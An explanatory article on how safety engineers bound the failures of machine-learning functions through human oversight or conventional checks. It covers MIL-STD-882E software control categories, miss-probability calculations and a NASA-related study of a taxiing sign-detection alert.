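# Documenting whether human oversight or conventional checks can bound the failures of a machine-learning function

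## What it means to bound the failure of a machine-learning function

A machine-learning function is a system component whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Engineers now build such functions into cars, aircraft, medical devices and factory machines, where a wrong output can contribute to an accident. Safety engineers then have to bound the function's failures, which means showing that the resulting harm stays within a stated limit on frequency or severity.

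A driverless cart carries pallets across a warehouse and stops when a neural network, trained on labelled photographs, detects a person in its camera image. Sooner or later the network will miss someone, perhaps a worker in a dark jacket crouching beside a box, and before the cart goes into service somebody has to say what happens then. A supervisor might notice and press a stop button, or a pressure-sensitive bumper might touch the worker's leg and cut the motor. If the designers can show that one of these safeguards will stop the cart in time, they can accept a fair number of mistakes from the network. Otherwise, safety depends on the network itself, and they must document where it is weak, what data it learned from and how often it is correct. A 2021 US Navy study describes roughly this choice, and engineers who work under the civil standards for cars, aircraft and machinery face versions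 of it.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms are older than machine learning. In the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a hazard is a "real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap, an unplanned event causing death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. The cart rolling towards a worker it has not detected is a hazard. The collision would be the mishap, but it may not happen, because the worker may step aside. Severity rates the worst credible harm. The standard has four levels: catastrophic (a death, for instance, or a loss of $10 million or more), critical (permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put three or more people in hospital), marginal (an injury that costs working days) and negligible. Risk combines a mishap's severity with its probability. The two are rated separately, so a cart heavy enough to crush someone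 is rated catastrophic however rarely it hits anyone.

A safe state is a condition, such as stopped or disconnected, in which the hazard cannot occur. The cart can reach one easily but an aircraft in flight cannot, which matters a lot when designers choose a check.

The operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which designers intend the function to work, such as indoors with the lights on and a dry floor. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) warn that it is unrealistic to assume a system will always stay inside its domain, so the designers also have to plan for what it does outside. They define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. An argument that holds for one warehouse may therefore fail for another where skylights change the lighting.

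An integrity level is the degree of confidence required in a safety function. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety equipment, the levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The car standard ISO 26262 uses its own scale, ASIL. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives traffic lights as a possible SIL 1 system and an airliner's electronic flight controls as SIL 4. Higher levels typically require more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design and use.

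The rules that apply depend on the sector. The US military and its contractors use MIL-STD-882E for all kinds of defence systems, currently in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) edition. Makers of cars and car parts use ISO 26262. IEC 61508 covers industry in general, including process plants and machinery, and sector standards often build on it. Aviation developers follow DO-178C for airborne software, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is adding guidance on AI. The latest part of that guidance was still a proposed text when EASA (2026) presented it to Asian and Pacific regulators in September.

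A check is a person or component that can detect a wrong output of the machine-learning function and prevent the harm. Checks are either human or conventional. With a human in the loop, either a person must approve each action before the machine takes it, or a person watches and can stop it. Designers who write "human in the loop" without saying which of these very different jobs they mean have not described a check. A conventional check is hardware or software that contains no machine learning, such as the bumper or a monitor, which watches another component and overrides it or shuts it down when a rule is broken. MIL-STD-882E rates software partly by who or what else can intervene, using what it calls software control categories.

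### Why code review and exhaustive testing do not carry over

Engineers trust ordinary software largely because they can read it and test it. The bumper logic on the cart might be a single line that cuts the motor if the switch opens. A reviewer can trace that line to a written requirement, and a tester can try both positions of the switch. The same principle applies to larger programs, but they need better tools, such as automated code analysis and model checking.

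A reviewer who opens the cart's neural network finds a short program that multiplies and adds, followed by millions of numbers. Training set those numbers by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce a measure of error on the training photographs. No programmer chose any of them, and none corresponds to a requirement. The network extracts useful features from an image, but the National Academies committee explains that engineers have difficulty determining how it defines those features and where they stop applying, so they cannot inspect the internals to find gaps and errors. Researchers are working on ways to extract explanations from the numbers, but for now the committee thinks traditional methods of verifying code may not be sufficient for learned components.

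A review compares code with a specification, but a learned component has no written specification, a further difficulty that better inspection tools would not remove. Its specification is the set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every possible input. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that the network behaves sensibly between the examples it has seen, and sometimes it does not. The committee cites a classifier that was supposed to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. The classifier had learned a pattern that was really in the photographs, so the program contained no bug in the usual sense.

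Testing every input would settle the matter, but there are too many inputs to test. The number of possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 24,000 digits. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists two other obstacles. The first is the oracle problem, which is that a tester needs a reliable source for the right answer to each test. For photographs, that usually means a person labelling them. The second is the lack of a clear criterion for when to stop testing. In ordinary software, testers can measure how many of the program's statements their tests have executed. Researchers have proposed a counterpart for neural networks, which counts how many neurons the tests have activated. Such measures can point to systematic errors, but they do not reflect the fact that a network draws statistical inferences, and a test set can activate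 every neuron while the network still misclassifies a worker as a shadow.

The remaining method is sampling, which works for modest claims. If the detector finds the person in all of 3,000 randomly chosen scenes with someone in the cart's path, a team can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than about 1 in 1,000, provided the scenes resemble those the cart will meet. A claim of one in a billion would take about 3 billion scenes. Testing is just as impractical for systems that run continuously, since a billion hours of operation is about 115,000 years (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*).

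The most demanding standards require figures of that order. The National Academies committee compares an error rate of 5 percent, which it calls excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that engineers expect of critical subsystems. It judges the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose, because an ImageNet error is a mislabeled photograph, often a harmless one, while the safety figure measures failures of a whole subsystem. But the two rates differ by a factor of 50 million, and a network with one-hundredth the error rate would still leave a factor of 500,000.

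Exhaustive testing is possible in at least one special case. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied small networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each of their networks for horizontal manoeuvres takes three numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading. They divided these into 32, 41 and 41 steps, ran each network on all 53,792 combinations, and stored the correct advice in a lookup table wherever the network got it wrong. The networks for vertical manoeuvres had 4,053,465 combinations each. Together, a network and its table give the right answer at every point of the grid.

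This worked because the networks had few inputs and were only compressing a large table that already contained the right answers. Neither condition holds for the cart's camera. Even for the aircraft, the guarantee holds only at the grid points, and real encounters also fall between them.

For most learned functions, designers have to assume that some wrong outputs will get through and ask how the rest of the system handles them. The Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Safety* uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve can make even a thin-walled tank safe. Similarly, much of the work on making networks more accurate makes wrong outputs less likely, while a check, like the valve, can limit the harm they cause.

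### What a check has to do

The chemical industry has worked for about three decades on what counts as a check that can bound a failure. Its engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis, in which they trace one cause to one harmful consequence and list the independent layers that could stop the sequence. *Understanding IPL Boundaries* (Dowell, 2018) gives the rule of thumb for a layer as "Detect, Decide, Deflect". A layer must also be fast enough, strong enough and independent of the initial cause. Applied to a machine-learning function, these criteria give four requirements, all of which a candidate must meet to count as a check.

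To bound a failure, the human or conventional check must notice the error. This is difficult when the error is an omission, because a supervisor watching the cart on a screen sees it rolling down an aisle, just as it does in normal work. The bumper can detect an obstacle without identifying it.

The check must have a safe action available. For example, cutting the motor is safe for a cart on a level floor, but not for a cart without a brake on a ramp.

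A check must act in time. At 2 metres per second, the cart covers 3 metres in 1.5 seconds, so even an alert supervisor who needs that long to see the problem and press the button cannot protect a worker 3 metres ahead. The bumper acts only on contact, so it helps only if the cart is slow enough for the contact to be harmless. It then bounds the severity of the failure but not its frequency.

The check must also not fail for the same reason as the function. If the aisle is too dark for the network to pick out the worker, it may also be too dark for a supervisor watching through the same camera, but the bumper does not depend on light. A second network trained on the same photographs may have the same blind spot as the first.

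Dowell's main complaint is that engineers define a check too narrowly. A safety review may list only the tag number of a high-pressure alarm as a safeguard, but the alarm does nothing unless an operator hears it, decides to respond and closes a particular valve by hand. The safeguard also depends on every substitute operator being trained and on nobody having chained the valve open. Each of these links can fail, and their failure probabilities add up. Suppose the cart's bumper switch and its motor relay each fail once in 1,000 demands, but maintenance staff leave the bumper disconnected 1 percent of the time. The whole check then fails about 12 times in 1,000 demands, and about 10 of those failures come from the disconnected bumper. In Dowell's experience, very few installed safety functions rated SIL 2 or SIL 3 deliver more than SIL 1 protection, because their designers left out such human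 errors. This is one practitioner's judgment, not a survey, but leaving out human errors would also overstate the protection a stop button provides.

### The miss-probability formula

Layer of protection analysis, as AIChE's *Overview of Conditional Modifiers* summarises it, works from estimates of how often the cause occurs, how likely each layer is to fail and how severe the consequence would be. For a machine-learning function with a single check, the calculation is short:

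**probability of harm per demand = probability that the function fails × miss probability**

A demand is an occasion when the function has to get the answer right, which here means that a person is in the cart's path. The miss probability is the probability that the check fails to prevent harm, given that the function has failed. The formula is conservative because it counts every missed failure as harm, even though some workers will jump out of the way.

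The condition "given that the function has already failed" is easy to overlook. Suppose the detector fails once in 1,000 demands, and tests show that the check would miss 1 in 100 of all demands. If the two are independent, meaning that no shared cause makes them fail together, the check also misses 1 in 100 of the detector's failures, and harm follows once in 100,000 demands. If instead darkness makes both more likely to fail, and the check misses half of the detector's failures, harm follows once in 2,000 demands. The counts over a million demands are as follows.

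| In 1,000,000 demands | Independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| The detector fails | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The check would miss | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both on the same demand | 10 | 500 |
| Probability of harm per demand | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The first two rows are the same in both columns. A team that tests the detector and the check separately therefore can't tell which column it is in, although the harm differs fiftyfold. To find out, the team has to look at how the check performs when the detector fails, and collecting 100 such failures takes about 100,000 demands. Bloomfield and Rushby object to simply multiplying the two failure rates because developers have no way to validate the independence that the multiplication assumes. Researchers have developed theory on dependent failures to estimate how much credit a check can still be given.

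Designers can also use the formula to work out how reliable the check must be. If the limit is one harm in a million demands and the detector fails once in 1,000, the check may miss no more than one in 1,000 of the detector's failures. A check that misses half of them leaves 500 uncaught failures in every million demands, when the limit is one. The designers can then look for a check that works without light, restrict the operating domain to well-lit aisles, or slow the cart down until a collision does no harm.

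## How MIL-STD-882E rates software by who or what can intervene

The miss-probability formula starts from the probability that the function fails. In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense calls estimating that probability for software "difficult at best", because most software serves a single application and its reliability, unlike a relay's, cannot be worked out from past failures. The standard instead relies on a judgment of how much the software can do on its own and who or what could step in if it went wrong.

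The department wrote these rules in 2012 with ordinary code in mind, but they also cover learned functions. The standard defines software as computer instructions and data, which includes a neural network's trained weights as well as its program. DeLuca and Vega's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024) reports that, under department policy, the lead engineer of a defence programme applies the standard's method to hazards and consults a joint handbook for guidance on software risk.

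### From a hazard to a list of tasks

Suppose the US Army buys the warehouse cart. The safety team first identifies the hazard, a cart rolling towards a worker the detector has missed. The team enters it in a hazard tracking system, a log open to both the contractor and the government, and then rates its severity as catastrophic because the cart is heavy.

The team then asks how much control the detector has and what else could intervene, and assigns one of five software control categories. A matrix combines the category with the severity to give a software criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5 (no safety role). Each index has its own level-of-rigor tasks, the minimum analysis and testing that the programme must carry out. The results of those tasks are then used to assess the whole system's risk.

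### The five categories

In category 1, "autonomous", the software controls hazardous hardware, and nothing else can detect an error and intervene in a planned, safe way. The cart belongs in this category if it has only its detector.

Software falls into category 2, "semi-autonomous", when independent safety mechanisms have time to detect the problem and act. A bumper on a slow cart is such a mechanism, although the definition uses the plural and a strict reviewer might ask for a second one. Category 2 also includes software that only displays information on which an operator must act immediately. *Military Standard on Software Control Levels*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, gives the example of software that signals the need for a reactor shutdown with only seconds left.

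In Category 3, "redundant fault tolerant", the software may issue a command, but a "control entity" has to complete it, and each defined hazardous condition must have redundant, independent mechanisms. The standard's list of definitions omits "control entity", which could be a person or a device. On the cart, the detector might request movement while a relay runs the motor only if a laser scanner and the bumper circuit both report a clear path. A supervisor who approves each move could also complete the command, but the redundant mechanisms would still be required.

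The words "for each" mean that every hazardous condition needs its own coverage by independent mechanisms. For example, a tall load could strike a worker leaning out from a raised shelf, and neither a bumper nor a scanner at ankle height would detect that worker. The cart has no independent mechanism for that condition, however well the two devices protect people standing in the aisle. Category 3 also covers software that only supplies information for critical decisions, again where the system includes several independent mechanisms.

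Category 4 software, called "influential", produces information that an operator may use to make a decision, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap. An example would be a display of busy aisles that helps a supervisor plan the next day's routes. Category 5 software, such as a program that counts delivered pallets, has no safety role.

### How much time the operator has

A note to the definition of category 2 is oddly worded. In it, the Department of Defense assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response, which literally means the operator has just enough time or too little.

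If a person drives the cart remotely and the network only flashes a warning when it detects someone, the driver has 1.5 seconds to stop the cart when a worker is again 3 metres ahead. The wording covers a driver who needs 2 seconds, and so will hit the worker, but not one who needs 1 second and has time to spare. The sentence would make more sense reversed, with the time required not exceeding the time available. Its drafters may have meant that, or they may have wanted to describe an operator with no margin.

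The difference between categories 1 and 2 matters most for hazards of critical severity, one step below catastrophic, where category 1 leads to index 1 and category 2 to index 2. A team could avoid the heavier tasks of index 1 by naming an operator who cannot respond in time. To prevent this, the team can measure the operator's response time and the time available, and claim category 2 only when the response time is shorter.

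If a learned detector misses the worker, no warning appears on the display and the driver has nothing to respond to. The definition covers this case, since it describes software whose failure will allow the mishap or fail to prevent it. Unless the driver can also see the aisle some other way, the driver only follows the software's advice and cannot check it.

### What an independent check is worth

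The matrix gives these criticality indices:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 4 requires safety-specific testing. At index 3 the testing must be in-depth, and the programme must also analyse the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. The standard gives little further detail about these tasks. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) similarly criticises the standard's lack of detail on mitigation and proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, the car standard.

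In the catastrophic column, categories 1 and 2 both have index 1, so fitting the cart with a bumper may protect a worker's leg but does not reduce the required tasks. Only the redundant mechanisms of category 3 change the index to 2, which does not require code analysis.

That duty is the hardest to meet for a learned function. The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) divides code-level analysis into methods such as tracing how data move through a program, tracing the order in which its instructions run, inspecting the code by eye and proving it correct. A team can apply some of these methods to the cart's network, but they reveal very little. In a typical image network, the instructions run in the same order whether or not a worker is present, and almost every pixel can influence the output. A proof of correctness would need a written specification,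 which a learned component lacks.

Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, advises designers who want a lower category to consider adding hardware controls or operator verification, partly because this can save the expense of code analysis. A programme could do that analysis for ordinary software, but probably could not complete it in any useful sense for a neural network. The burden moves to the laser scanner and relay, and engineers can read any software these contain.

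This relief is only partial, because index 2 still requires analysis of requirements, architecture and design, which the missing specification also makes harder. Smith also warns that some operations cannot accommodate another interlock or human intervention.

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' implementation guide, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), divides the work into 13 tasks, the ninth of which is code-level analysis. It lets programmes tailor the level-of-rigor tasks if both the buyer and the developer approve. The two could therefore agree on tests better suited to a neural network, although the standard's own guidance expects tailored tasks to meet or exceed the originals.

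### When nobody completes the tasks

A programme can go ahead without completing the tasks, but someone has to formally accept the consequences. If the work is missing or incomplete, the team must record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. For index 1, the programme manager then decides, in writing, whether to pay for the work or to prepare a formal risk assessment for acceptance of a high risk.

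An authority designated under the department's acquisition rules must accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. For high and serious risks, a user representative must also formally agree. The government keeps the supporting documents, including a description of the exact system configuration, for the life of the system. Accident investigators can therefore find out who accepted the risk of the missing analysis and on what grounds.

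The "high" label is a default rather than a measurement. For hazards in general, the Department of Defense ranks a catastrophic mishap as high risk if it is at least "occasional", which an example scale in the standard defines as a probability of one in 1,000 or more. A cart whose detector misses one worker in 100,000 is also labelled high risk if nobody has completed the code analysis. This default stops a programme from assuming that risk is low because evidence is missing.

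If the team completes the tasks and finds a defect, an appendix suggests rating it by how many independent interlocks or human actions could still prevent a mishap. A defect that can lead directly to a catastrophic mishap, or that leaves no working interlock to prevent one, is a high risk. With one interlock or human action remaining, the risk is serious. With two it is medium, and with three it is low.

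This count treats a person and an interlock as equals, which is hard to reconcile with the standard's order of preference for safety measures. That order places engineered devices above warnings, and warnings above procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, the standard advises against relying on procedures, training, signs and protective equipment alone. A supervisor with a stop button may count as one barrier but still be much weaker than the bumper.

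### Assuming that the software always fails

Some teams still need an accident probability for the whole system. They often use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Where several failures must all occur, engineers multiply their probabilities. Smith quotes the handbook's rule for software, which is to enter a failure probability of 1 unless analysis or other assurance supports a lower value.

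In the miss-probability formula, this leaves

**probability of harm per demand = 1 × miss probability**

and the whole claim now rests on the check. Smith works through the categories with assumed failure probabilities of one in 1,000 for an operator and one in 10,000 for a hardware mechanism. Software in category 1 has nothing behind it, so the accident probability is 1. Two hardware mechanisms reduce it to one in 100 million, and three to one in a trillion.

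The rule never gives a harm rate below the actual one, because harm requires the check to miss and so cannot happen more often than the check misses. In the earlier example, the check would miss one demand in 100, so the rule gives a harm rate of one in 100, which is higher than the actual rate with or without a shared cause. The figure is pessimistic, but the team no longer has to show that the detector and the check fail independently.

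That protection does not cover the checks themselves. Smith's figure of one in 100 million holds only if the two hardware mechanisms never fail for a common reason. If a single fault, such as a damaged power cable, disabled both once in 100,000 demands, the failure probability would be about a thousand times higher.

Smith models this kind of category 2 software as a failed display combined with an operator error, and multiplies a probability of 1 for the first by one in 1,000 for the second. That error rate is plausible only for operators who receive the warning. A remote driver whose screen stays blank will miss the hazard nearly every time, so the error rate should be close to 1.

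In Smith's larger example, a fictitious launching system, the probability of an inadvertent launch is about one in a million if software and firmware are assumed certain to fail. Lowering the software figure from 1 to 0.1 cuts that probability to about 4 in a trillion, so a tenfold change in the assumption improves the result more than 250,000 times. A drop that large means that the tree multiplies several software failures as if they were independent, which could be badly wrong for several networks trained on the same photographs.

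The handbook's exception is also open to interpretation. For example, reviewers would have to decide whether a test on 3,000 scenes without a miss is sufficient "supporting analysis" for a figure of one in 1,000.

### Authority is not reliability

Two detectors with the same job get the same category even if one misses one worker in ten and the other misses one in 100,000. An engineer might reasonably object that the categories measure how much authority software has, but not how well it works.

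The Department of Defense accepts the description. It warns readers not to confuse software criticality with risk, because the matrix leaves out the likelihood of a software-caused mishap. A low index number means the software deserves more scrutiny, whereas in the hardware risk index it can mean the design is unacceptable. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, because a team can assign the category early in design, before it has any test results, and cannot lower it with an optimistic reliability estimate.

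The objection to ignoring reliability is stronger for learned functions. The argument for ignoring it was that nobody could estimate it, but engineers can estimate a detector's error rate by testing it on samples, at least for modest claims and familiar conditions. The standard lets them use these results in the final risk assessment, although even excellent results do not change the category or remove the duty to analyse code.

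The same gap affects the check, where it is more dangerous. The category depends on whether independent mechanisms exist and have time to act, not on how often they succeed. A bumper that staff sometimes leave disconnected could result in the same category as one that is always connected. Other parts of the standard require the team to verify that each safety measure works, so a careful programme should discover the problem. But to bound a failure, the team needs the check's miss probability as well as the category.

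### The revision and official guidance on machine learning

The standard has no guidance specific to machine learning, as *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) points out. An Air Force command drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. Its cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking" and explained that software hazard analysis had long assumed deterministic software. The draft brought machine learning into the software assurance process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its AI criticality matrix and index were unfinished. These would have served the same purpose for learned functions as the existing matrix does for code.

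The following month, defence standardization officials decided to set up a joint working group to settle the broader question of whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a civil one. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the group identified 31 candidate standards and found only one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected that standard in December 2022, partly because it lacked a mandatory risk matrix and contractually binding requirements. The department issued Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E in September 2023, mainly to add considerations of civilian harm. None of the changes Hales lists affects the software categories.

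In an October 2024 briefing, the Department of Defense reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard and ranked them by priority. The briefing did not list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern machine learning. Revising the standard was still only one option. If the department chose it, the Air Force would prepare MIL-STD-882F in increments and then decide what to leave for 882G.

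The replacement had not come out by the second half of 2026. In September 2025, the department's web page *System Safety Engineering* still listed the working group as updating the standard. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), listed Change 1 as active and most current in June 2026, and the reference site AcqNotes still listed it as the standard in August.

Official guidance on machine learning exists outside the standard, and much of it is about testing. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends involving testers from the start of development, writing requirements that they can test, and supplementing physical tests with mathematical methods of verification. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including those that use neural networks.

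The closest official counterpart to the level-of-rigor tasks appears in a training course on AI system safety. DeLuca and Vega list the course's sources, which include both MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 and "Machine Learning and Level of Rigor System Safety Guidance". Such guidance therefore exists in some form, but the department has not added it to the standard.

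## The pilot as the check: a taxiing alert that reads airport signs

MIL-STD-882E sorts software into categories, while civil aviation engineers also set numerical limits on failures. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through one such limit for a neural network designed to detect No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The pilot serves as the check on the network by looking for the same signs through the windscreen.

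A No Entry sign marks a place that aircraft must not enter, such as the wrong end of a one-way taxiway. A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead, and the network checks each image for a sign. A short conventional program counts the detections, and if there are enough in a run of 12 images, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues designed the system and first assessed its safety in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, revised both the design and the assessment. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the alert.

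### Why a missed sign counts as minor

Pilots already have to watch for signs and slow down before a restricted area. Pai treats this as the primary safety barrier and the alert as an extra layer for when the crew is distracted, so an aircraft whose alert fails is about as safe as one that never had an alert. Both studies therefore rate the failure as minor, which in aviation means a slight loss of safety margin or a slight increase in the crew's workload.

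The pilot is a better check than a warehouse supervisor who watches through the cart's own camera. The pilot's view does not depend on the camera, and the pilot is looking for signs anyway, so nobody has to notice that the network has failed. Fog or bad fading could still make both the pilot and the network miss a sign.

The minor rating limits the average probability of a failure to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, a limit called the quantitative safety objective. The rating also determines the development assurance level, which governs how rigorously engineers must develop and test a component. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no safety effect. Minor failures correspond to level D.

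Conventional software gets an assurance level but no numerical limit, because the drafters of DO-178C deliberately avoided failure probabilities. Pai expects regulators to require both for learned components. A trained network always gives the same answer for the same image, so it does not fail at random as a worn relay might. Pai can still give it a failure probability, because the images the aircraft encounters vary by chance.

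Pai also corrects the earlier assessment, which equated a missed sign with a loss of the alert function. The network can overlook a sign while every part of the system is working. A self-test would then find no fault, and the crew would have no reason to look harder.

### From 1 in 1,000 to a miss rate per image

The limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour covers every cause of a failed alert, including broken hardware. In the 2024 study, Dmitriev and colleagues used a fault tree to allocate 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, or 4 in 10,000, to signs that the network misses. They assumed an average flight of four hours with two No Entry signs, so the allocation is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

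Pai gives the result both "per flight" and "per taxi operation", but then uses it as the probability of missing one sign. Only the per-sign reading fits the halving, because two signs at 2 × 10⁻⁴ each add up to the 4 × 10⁻⁴ allowed for the flight.

The network can be much less accurate than this on single images. Pai's program confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 images, so the system misses the sign only if the network misses it in 7 or more. If every image has the same miss probability p and the images are independent, then

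**P(sign missed) = the sum, for m from 7 to 12, of C(12, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ**

where C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten thus gives a system that misses one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the limit. The system reaches the limit at about p = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

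The same formula gives these results for neighbouring thresholds, against a limit of 200 missed signs per million:

| Images that must show the sign, out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image within the limit | Signs missed per million at a 10 percent miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 3 |
| 6 | 12% | 50 |
| 7 | 8% | 541 |

A lower threshold catches more signs but also causes more false alarms, because it takes fewer mistaken detections to trigger the alert. Pai ignores false alarms by assuming that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The 2024 design had a threshold of 5 and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image, which its designers calculated with a less exact formula. By Pai's formula, that combination misses about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

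### Twelve images of the same sign

The improvement from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20,000 comes entirely from treating the 12 images as independent chances to see the sign. But the camera takes them within about a second, from nearly the same direction, so if glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next.

In the extreme case, the network gives the same answer for all 12 images. It then misses one sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit. In a milder case, one sign in 100 is so faded that the network misses it in nine images out of ten, and the network does slightly better on the other signs, so its average miss rate is still 10 percent. The system then overlooks almost every faded sign, or about one sign in 100 overall, which is 50 times the limit. For the system to stay within the limit, such signs would have to be rarer than about 1 in 6,700.

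Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, so the formula's conditions are not met, but argues that the formula is only used to set requirements and that engineers must verify the component on realistic image sequences without assuming independence. This argument holds for the requirement on the whole component, which is to miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. The requirement on single images is not enough alone, because the network in the faded-sign example meets it and the system still fails.

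Testing the whole component is feasible. By the same arithmetic as for the warehouse detector, about 15,000 approaches to signs without a miss would support the limit with 95 percent confidence. Pai calculates that a team needs at least 26,393 independent samples to estimate the error rate per image to within 0.012. A camera taking ten images a second could record that many in 44 minutes, but consecutive images would not be independent. The team would need separate approaches, preferably to different signs at different airports and in different weather.

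### The reaction-time budget

An alert is useful only if the pilot can still stop. In both studies the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.43 metres per second, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by at most 6 metres per second squared. The greatest distance at which the network has to detect a sign is 85 metres. These parameters give the following budget:

| Stage | Calculation | Distance |
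|---|---|---|
| The pilot reacts | 15.43 × 3 | 46.3 m |
| The aircraft brakes to a stop | 15.43² ÷ (2 × 6) | 19.8 m |
| Left for detection | 85 − 46.3 − 19.8 | 18.9 m |

At 30 knots the aircraft covers the remaining 18.9 metres in 1.2 seconds, so the camera and network have to process about ten images a second to complete a run of 12.

This budget has little slack. A pilot who takes 4 seconds to react leaves 0.2 seconds for detection, enough for two images. If a slippery surface halves the deceleration, braking takes 39.7 metres, and reaction and braking together take 86 metres, more than the 85 available. Designers could gain time by restricting the operating domain to lower speeds. At 20 knots, 4.4 seconds remain for detection.

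Pai takes the 3 seconds from the earlier study and does not test any pilots. That figure is for a pilot responding to an alert, but there is no alert when the network misses the sign. The pilot then has to spot the sign unaided from at least 66 metres away, or from somewhat closer if already prepared to brake.

### When the system brakes by itself

Automatic braking removes the need for the 46 metres allowed for the pilot. That leaves 65 metres, or 4.2 seconds, in which the camera could supply about 40 images instead of 12. The designers could use the extra images to reject more false alarms.

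They would need to, because the pilot can no longer dismiss a false alarm before the aircraft acts on it. A mistaken alert briefly distracts the crew, but sudden hard braking could injure anyone standing in the cabin, even if the pilot then releases the brakes.

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) compare three uses of a similar sign reader. They assign level D if it only gives pilots information about signs, since the pilot still watches the surroundings and controls the aircraft. They assign level C if it triggers a cockpit warning or automatic braking in a hazardous situation, and level B or A, depending on the category of aircraft, if it is used for fully autonomous taxiing.

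Their scheme puts a cockpit warning at level C, while the minor rating in Pai's study corresponds to level D. The two systems differ partly because the 2023 warning also covers aircraft that cross a holding position without a controller's approval. But several of the same researchers worked on both designs, so the rating seems to depend on fine judgments about the pilot's role, and another team could reasonably judge differently.

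Level C normally corresponds to a major failure, for which the usual limit on large aeroplanes is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, a hundred times stricter than for a minor one. If the limit on missed signs were also made a hundred times stricter, at 2 in a million, Pai's formula would lower the permitted miss rate per image only from 12 percent to 6 percent. Halving the network's errors would make missed signs a hundred times rarer only if the images were independent, so the formula becomes more misleading as the limit gets stricter.

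To reach level C, Dmitriev and colleagues ran two different networks in parallel. Different people developed them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A conventional monitor compares the results and blocks the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign, or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little. This way, each network needs only level D.

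The monitor helps prevent false braking, because both networks would have to make the same mistake. But it makes missed signs more likely, because one network's failure to detect a sign blocks the other's correct detection. If each network independently missed 10 percent of images, the pair would miss 19 percent. With Pai's threshold of 6, the system would then miss nearly 3 signs in 1,000, about 14 times the limit. The monitor marks a blocked output as invalid, which designers could use to warn the crew, but it has nothing to compare when both networks miss the sign.

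The training data are also a problem for braking, because the 2023 requirements call for images of signs from 10 to 16 metres away. An aircraft at 30 knots needs 20 metres for braking alone, so a team that reused these data for emergency braking would have tested the network only at distances too short for that aircraft to stop.

### When pilots come to rely on the alert

The minor rating depends on pilots looking for signs as carefully as they did before they had the alert. But after months in which the alert has caught every sign, a busy crew could reasonably start to take its silence to mean that the way is clear.

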